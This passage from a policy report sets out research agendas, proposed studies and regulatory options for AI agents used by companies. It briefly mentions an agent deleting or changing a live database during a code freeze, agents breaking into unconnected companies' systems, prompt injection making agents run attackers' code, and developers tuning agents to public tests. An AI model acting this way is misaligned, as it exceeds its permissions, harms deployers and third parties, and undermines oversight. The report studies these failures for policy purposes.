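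Those who prefer to rely on existing law can cite the shop as an example. Its customers have clear rights, its suppliers have contracts, and courts have long experience with companies that blame their equipment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson made a related point when they objected to treating agent failures as technical mysteries rather than corporate failures. Lawmakers also risk writing rules that fit only today's agents just as the technology changes.

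Existing law works much less well for a company that finds a stranger's agent in its network. The company depends on the operator for notice and evidence, and its negligence claim may fail because the loss is purely financial. Courts could slowly fill some of these gaps, but only if victims bring cases, and a small firm with a £20,000 loss may not risk the legal costs. Legislators could leave refunds to ordinary contract law and first give these victims a right to the agent's records and a claim that does not require proof of carelessness.

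## Setting a research agenda that the parties can share

Insurers lack the data to price agent failures, and nobody knows how carefully people will check an agent's work after using it for a year. Much of this evidence already exists, but it is split among companies. Since June 2025, several groups have published lists of the research needed on agents, and companies and regulators can answer some of the listed questions only by working together.

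### Four published agendas

Partnership on AI's *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* (Pratt and Khan, 2025) is written mainly for policymakers. It lists 12 main questions and 45 sub-questions, drawn from published research and discussions with the organisation's partners. Three of the main questions cover how agents differ from earlier AI, which laws already apply, and how governments are responding. Four are about impact: how people will use agents, how large the benefits and risks might be, and which problems the market will correct on its own. The other five cover interventions, such as regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of a product), monitoring after deployment, and licensing.

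In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann record what more than 100 contributors could agree on. It covers technical research, not policy. Its priorities for agents include tests that predict reliability in real use, defences against prompt injection, real-time monitoring, attacks on several agents working together, and ways to identify agents. The companion report adds a list of gaps, including self-improving agents, the supply chain for tools, insurance and liability, and how human oversight changes after deployment.

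The earliest agenda, *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, June 2025), covers security. It reports on a workshop that the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences held with the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. It groups the work under three aims: protecting agents from attackers, protecting what users entrust to agents, and protecting everyone else from malicious agents. It labels each proposed action as an open problem, a research need, an engineering need or a communication need.

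A fourth agenda focuses on measurement. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution in October 2025. It compares the field to the Wright brothers' first flights, impressive under controlled conditions but far from dependable.

| Agenda | Method | Main concern | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
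| Pratt and Khan | Literature and talks with partners | What policymakers need to know | Groups of agents, insurance and self-changing agents are not among the 12 main questions |
| Casper and Mindermann | Consensus after an international meeting | Technical methods | Policy choices |
| Nichols and colleagues | Workshop of industry and academic researchers | Attacks on agents and by agents | An order of priority |
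| Tabassi and colleagues | Workshop of experts from several sectors | How to measure agents | Agent identity and insurance |

All four call for better evidence about how agents behave in realistic conditions, and three emphasize groups of agents. This agreement is not fully independent, because some of the same people and organizations were involved in more than one of these efforts. Elham Tabassi contributed to the Singapore Consensus and sits on Partnership on AI's policy committee. Two people from Partnership on AI also contributed to the Consensus. The computer scientist Dawn Song advised the Schmidt Sciences workshop and sat on the Consensus's steering committee.

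The agendas are less help in deciding what to do first. Nichols and colleagues set no priorities, and the contributors to the Consensus disagreed about theirs. One way to choose is to look for questions that a company cannot answer with its own data, because these will stay unanswered unless somebody organises the work. Six of them matter to a deployer like the shop with the refund agent:

| Question | Developers know | Deployers know | Regulators know | What blocks sharing |
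|---|---|---|---|---|
| How reliable are agents in real use? | Test scores, and faults that clients report | Which results were wrong | Complaints and serious incidents | Fear of bad publicity |
| Does oversight last as users gain trust? | How often and how quickly people approve | Which approvals were mistakes | What the law expects of reviewers | Staff privacy, and fear of showing that a safeguard fails |
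| How can investigators link one agent's actions across companies? | What the model and scaffolding did | Whose case it was | Separate reports from each company | Customer privacy and incompatible logs |
| How do rival firms' agents behave together? | How copies of their own agent interact | Their own agent's offers and prices | Prices across the market | Competition law and trade secrets |
| What do failures cost? | Which clients use the same version | The loss from each failure | Insurers' reserves and some claims | Fear of higher premiums |
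| How should anyone assess an agent that changes itself? | How the agent learns | What it has learned from their customers | How it behaved when assessed | Personal data and business secrets in its memory |

### Reliability in real use

Rabanser and colleagues report that unreliability was the most common concern about AI in a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people. Yet many companies cannot say how reliable their own products are. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies that sell AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that model updates improved their products, 19 relied on developers to do the testing as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria for judging the results. The sample is small, but companies that don't specialize in AI are unlikely to do better.

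Deployers have coped partly by limiting how much agents do without human involvement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 deployment teams. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before they needed a person, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. Agents have improved much since 2025, so deployers may now allow longer runs. The survey also can't show how often the agents were wrong.

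Rabanser and colleagues' measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety could give deployers a common way to report failures, but someone still has to test whether good scores before release predict good results afterwards. Suppose 20 shops use the same version of a refund agent. Each shop could have experienced staff decide 1,000 randomly chosen requests again without seeing the agent's answers, and the developer could supply its test scores for similar requests. If a shop found ten errors, its true error rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. That range is too wide to rank the shops, but the 20,000 cases together would show whether the developer's tests were badly wrong, and for which kinds of request. A regulator or university could collect the results and publish them without naming the shops, which would ease their fear of bad publicity.

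### Whether oversight lasts

The best evidence on this comes from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public projects. They submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

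The change did not seem to come from general leniency or easier work, since approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period and the agents' contributions stayed about the same size. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had grown used to approving. They argue that reviewers who had learned to trust better code would have kept inspecting it as closely, so the drop in comments points to habit. This argument is weak, because better code gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. Yu and colleagues also had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents' developers updated them during the study.

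Interviews suggest that both explanations are partly right. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. They sometimes chose to check less, but at other times they stopped checking properly without noticing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's study of its own users found that approval habits change with experience, but it could not show how many bad actions people missed.

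Planting errors would show whether staff approve refunds out of habit or because they have good reason to trust the agent. The shop could add incorrect refunds, all equally hard to spot, to the approval queue throughout the year. If staff caught 60% of them in the first month and 40% in the twelfth, their checking would have got worse, even if the agent had improved. About 100 planted refunds in each of those months would be enough to detect a drop that large. The developer would need to supply records of how long each approval took, and several deployers would have to take part, because a result from one approval screen may not apply to another. The researchers should report results for whole teams, since staff will otherwise worry that their employer is collecting evidence against them.

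### A trial of two approval rules

Even if the shop knew that its staff were getting careless, it would still have to find a better approval rule. Under its present rule, staff must approve large refunds and refunds to new accounts. The shop could compare this with a rule that also sends staff requests from customers who have had a claim refused before. It would assign each request to one of the two rules at random and count the wrong decisions under each.

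The number of requests it needs depends on the error rates under the two rules, p₁ and p₂:

requests per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the rules were equally good, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of wrongly finding a difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size.

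If the new rule cuts errors from 1% to 0.8%, the shop needs

7.84 × 0.0178 ÷ 0.000004 ≈ 35,000 requests per group

At 10,000 requests a day, it could run both groups in a week. But a serious error, such as a payment to a stranger, might happen only once in 10,000 requests. If the new rule cut this to 0.8 in 10,000, the shop would need

7.84 × 0.00018 ÷ 0.0000000004 ≈ 3.5 million requests per group

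The second trial would take one shop almost two years, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times. Both trials require about 350 errors under the old rule and 280 under the new one. Rare errors take much longer to accumulate, so deployers have to pool their data to study them. Twenty shops of the same size could finish the second trial in five weeks.

The shops wouldn't have to exchange customer records. Each could send an independent body four numbers: its counts of requests and errors under each rule. Every shop should use both rules, so that the body can compare them within each shop before combining the results. If half the shops used one rule and half the other, a difference between furniture customers and lamp customers could easily hide an improvement of 0.2 in 10,000. The shops would also have to agree on what counts as an error, and this may take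 longer than the trial.

The simple calculation is too optimistic for two reasons. Staff who work under both rules on the same day get tired from the combined prompts, so the more tiring rule would also worsen the other's results. The shop could use each rule on alternate days, but then ordinary variation between days would make the rules harder to compare. If the true error rate typically varied by 0.1 percentage points from day to day, the first trial would take at least two weeks instead of one.

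The errors are also hard to find. If a careful check takes two minutes, checking all 70,000 requests in the first trial would take more than 2,300 hours, and checking the second trial would be impractical. Complaints would miss many errors because customers rarely report being overpaid. For rare errors, the trial should use outcomes that show up in another company's records. The payment company, for instance, can automatically report every refund that went to a card other than the one used to pay.

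### Agents that meet agents from other companies

Investigators also need such links between companies' records after an incident. Chan points out that training a model to behave well does not assure the companies it deals with that a person will answer for its actions. Casper and Mindermann find that companies are converging on credentials that identify agents, but that compliance is uneven. Some popular agents ignore the robots.txt files in which websites state what automated visitors may access. Companies mostly monitor agents only within their own systems.

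Researchers could test how well tracing works by using invented customers. The shop, the agent developer and the payment company could send 1,000 artificial refunds through their systems and plant 100 faults. One team of investigators would get the companies' ordinary logs, and another would get logs with a shared reference for each case. The researchers would measure how many faults each team traced to the right company, how long it took, and how much personal information the investigators would have seen if the customers had been real. If the shared reference helped little, companies could avoid the privacy risk of introducing it.

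Researchers know much less about how agents from rival firms behave when they interact. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and Controls for Multi‑Agent Systems* (2026) offers a framework for agents that work across organisational boundaries, and the Cooperative AI Foundation wants test environments for agents that interact. A developer can test copies of its own agent against each other, but a real market contains agents the developer has never seen.

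Suppose five lamp sellers each enter a pricing agent in a simulated market, with its instructions hidden from the other sellers. The organisers know the lamps' costs, so they can calculate what prices would be under normal competition. They run many markets in which all the agents use the same model and many in which the models differ. If prices settled well above the competitive level mainly when the models matched, competition authorities would have a reason to monitor how many sellers depend on one model supplier. A competition authority should supervise the test, because rivals who shared their pricing methods directly with each other could break competition law.

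### What failures cost

Many insurers already cover agent failures without having decided to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in "silent" coverage. These policies neither mention nor exclude agents, so the insurer has not charged for the risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes the need for a missing measurement, one that connects an agent's observed behaviour, its setting and the customers exposed to it with the sums an insurer might pay.

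A one-year study of 500 deployers would be too small for insurers to set premiums precisely. Insurers would collect data on each deployer's losses, along with each agent's model, payment limits and volume of work. If each deployer has a 1% chance of losing £50,000 that year, the fair premium before expenses is £500. But the study would probably record only about five losses, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, and so with a fair premium anywhere from £160 to £1,170.

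Reports of near-misses would help insurers a great deal, because near-misses are far more common than losses. If deployers also reported every wrong payment that a limit had blocked, insurers could learn which agents attempt wrong payments most often. Deployers will withhold these reports if they expect higher premiums as a result, so an independent body should collect them and give insurers only the combined figures.

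Even good records cannot show how often a shared model will fail at every deployer at once, because insurers would see few incidents in the year before such a failure. But the developer knows which clients use each version, so an insurance regulator could ask for that list in confidence and calculate what each insurer would owe if one version failed for a day at every deployer that insurer covers.

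### Agents that change themselves

An agent that learns from its work may behave differently a month after its approval. Casper and Mindermann say assessors will have to treat such an agent as something that keeps changing. Tabassi and colleagues add that one score can't sum up agents that adapt to individual users, because two people may in effect be using different agents.

Developers and deployers could measure how lasting memory affects agents' error rates by giving 20 shops agents that are identical at the start. Ten of the agents would keep a lasting memory and ten would start each case afresh. Every month, researchers would copy each agent into a sandbox, test the copy on about 2,300 old requests it had not seen, and delete the copy so that the agent learned nothing from the test. This many requests is roughly enough to detect a doubling of an agent's error rate from 1% to 2%. The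 researchers would take only the scores out of the shop, leaving the memory there to protect its customers' data.

Regulators could use the results to decide how long an approval should last. If some agents got clearly worse within three months, an annual assessment would come too late. But an average across the 20 shops could hide a shop whose customers had taught the agent a bad habit, so the researchers should also report the worst case. They would learn little from the test about agents that rewrite their own code, because those agents may change suddenly instead of drifting.

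### Ways to share evidence

Regulatory sandboxes let companies test agents under official supervision. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes one of the few completed examples. For about four months from August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents checked government websites, tested chatbots for safety and helped people apply for social assistance. They correctly identified dead pages and filler text that the testers had planted on the websites. The project also highlighted the risk that prompt injection could make an agent run an attacker's code.

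The project gave the agencies useful practice, but their summary describes the results without giving failure rates, so another government can't compare them with its own. Google, which helped run the project, also sells agents. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires member states to have regulatory sandboxes and allows them to run these jointly. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) recommends a minimum package of evidence in a common format, so that authorities could compare results from the same test. Without such a package, a company might have to repeat its trial in each country, and the authorities would still learn little from each other.

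Researchers can't compare two defences if each team tests its own in a different setting. Nichols and colleagues' workshop therefore strongly recommended a shared testbed, a standard environment where anyone can test an agent. Governments have begun to work together on testing methods. Institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK have held three joint testing exercises, and AISI describes the third as an effort to find common best practices for testing agents. Researchers can use a testbed to study rival pricing agents or planted faults, but not to establish how staff will behave after a year of approving agents' actions in real work. Developers may also tune their agents to a public test, so the organisers should keep some tasks secret and replace them often.

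Shared research needs funding. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can support independent evaluators, and Nichols and colleagues ask which security work is critical but unlikely to become a product. A shared testbed is a plausible example, since all deployers benefit from it whether or not they contribute. A small charge on all suppliers of agents would be fairer than relying on the few that volunteer to pay.

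Researchers can also work with a company's own data if the company allows it. But when access is voluntary, a company can choose friendly researchers and stop a study that is going badly. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks. A similar rule for AI agents could let researchers run their analysis on the company's machines and take away only the results. It would work better for a large developer than for a shop, which may have nobody to prepare the data.

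Incident databases are the cheapest shared project to start. Casper and Mindermann compare them to the accident data that competing aircraft manufacturers pool. Aviation also has a way to get people to report their own mistakes. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports of near-misses since 1976, and it can't punish the pilots who send them. But an incident database can't be used to calculate failure rates unless companies also report how much work their agents did. An agent with thirty reported incidents has a lower incident rate than one with three if it handled a hundred times as many requests.

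### Trade secrets, privacy and competition law

Companies often have good reasons to keep an agent's instructions or a model's training secret, but much weaker reasons to hide how often the agent sends money to the wrong person, because a competitor can't copy a product from its failure rate. Most of the studies proposed above need only failure counts and similar results. When a study depends on the agent's instructions, researchers can read them under a confidentiality agreement or test the agent through a service that keeps them hidden.

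Privacy is harder to protect in studies that link records. Replacing customers' names with codes doesn't make the data anonymous if a company can still work out who the customers are, and a refund history with dates and amounts can identify someone. The trial of approval rules avoids this problem by sharing only totals, and the tracing study does so by using invented customers. Studies of rare failures may still need real cases, but researchers could examine those records where they are held and take away only the findings.

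Competition law forbids rivals from sharing information that could help them coordinate, such as their future prices. Error counts are much safer to share, but the number of refund requests could reveal how much a shop sells. An independent body can therefore combine the shops' figures before any of them sees the total. Companies might still refuse to share out of caution, and some may use the law as an excuse. A competition authority could settle many of these cases by publishing examples of exchanges it would not object to.

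### Evidence first, or rules now?

Partnership on AI's agenda advises policymakers to promote evidence gathering rather than prescriptive regulation. It argues that nobody yet knows how people will use agents or what the effects will be, and that slow adoption gives governments time to prepare. A rule written too early could force deployers to buy the wrong safeguard, and the rule may be hard to repeal once companies have paid for that safeguard.

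The agenda dates from September 2025, and its claim about having time looks much less plausible now. Since then, a great many people have started using OpenClaw, and agents have broken into the systems of unconnected companies. Partnership on AI's later *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* also calls for transparency standards, secure protocols and ways to hold someone accountable, alongside controlled environments for testing policies.

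The case for acting now comes from Casper and Mindermann, who conclude that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to prevent them. They think the market did not give companies enough reason to use those methods. The cases described earlier fit this explanation well. It did not take more research to know that it was dangerous to give Replit's agent permission to change a live database during a freeze, or to run Anthropic's tests with an open internet connection.

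But this argument supports only safeguards known to work. Human approval is widely recommended, but Anthropic's testers let most of the planted commands through.

Lawmakers should also ask for more evidence when a safeguard costs more. If a failure would cost £50,000, a safeguard that costs £100 a year is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that failure by more than 0.2 percentage points. A safeguard that costs £2,000 a year has to lower it by more than four points. Keeping a test off the internet or putting a payment limit in ordinary software is usually cheap, and governments could require both now for agents that can do serious damage. They should trial expensive measures, such as a second reviewer for every payment, before requiring them.

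Waiting for evidence also assumes that it will arrive, but companies can keep their failures private, and those with the worst records have the most reason to. Casper and Mindermann therefore ask policymakers to set up reporting that produces evidence for researchers. Those who want evidence first should support a duty to report serious failures, along with the amount of work the agent did.

Lawmakers could set an expiry date for safeguards that seem useful but remain unproven. For example, a requirement for human approval might lapse after three years unless trials had shown that it prevents errors. Companies would then have a reason to share their data, whether they wanted to keep the rule or get rid of it.
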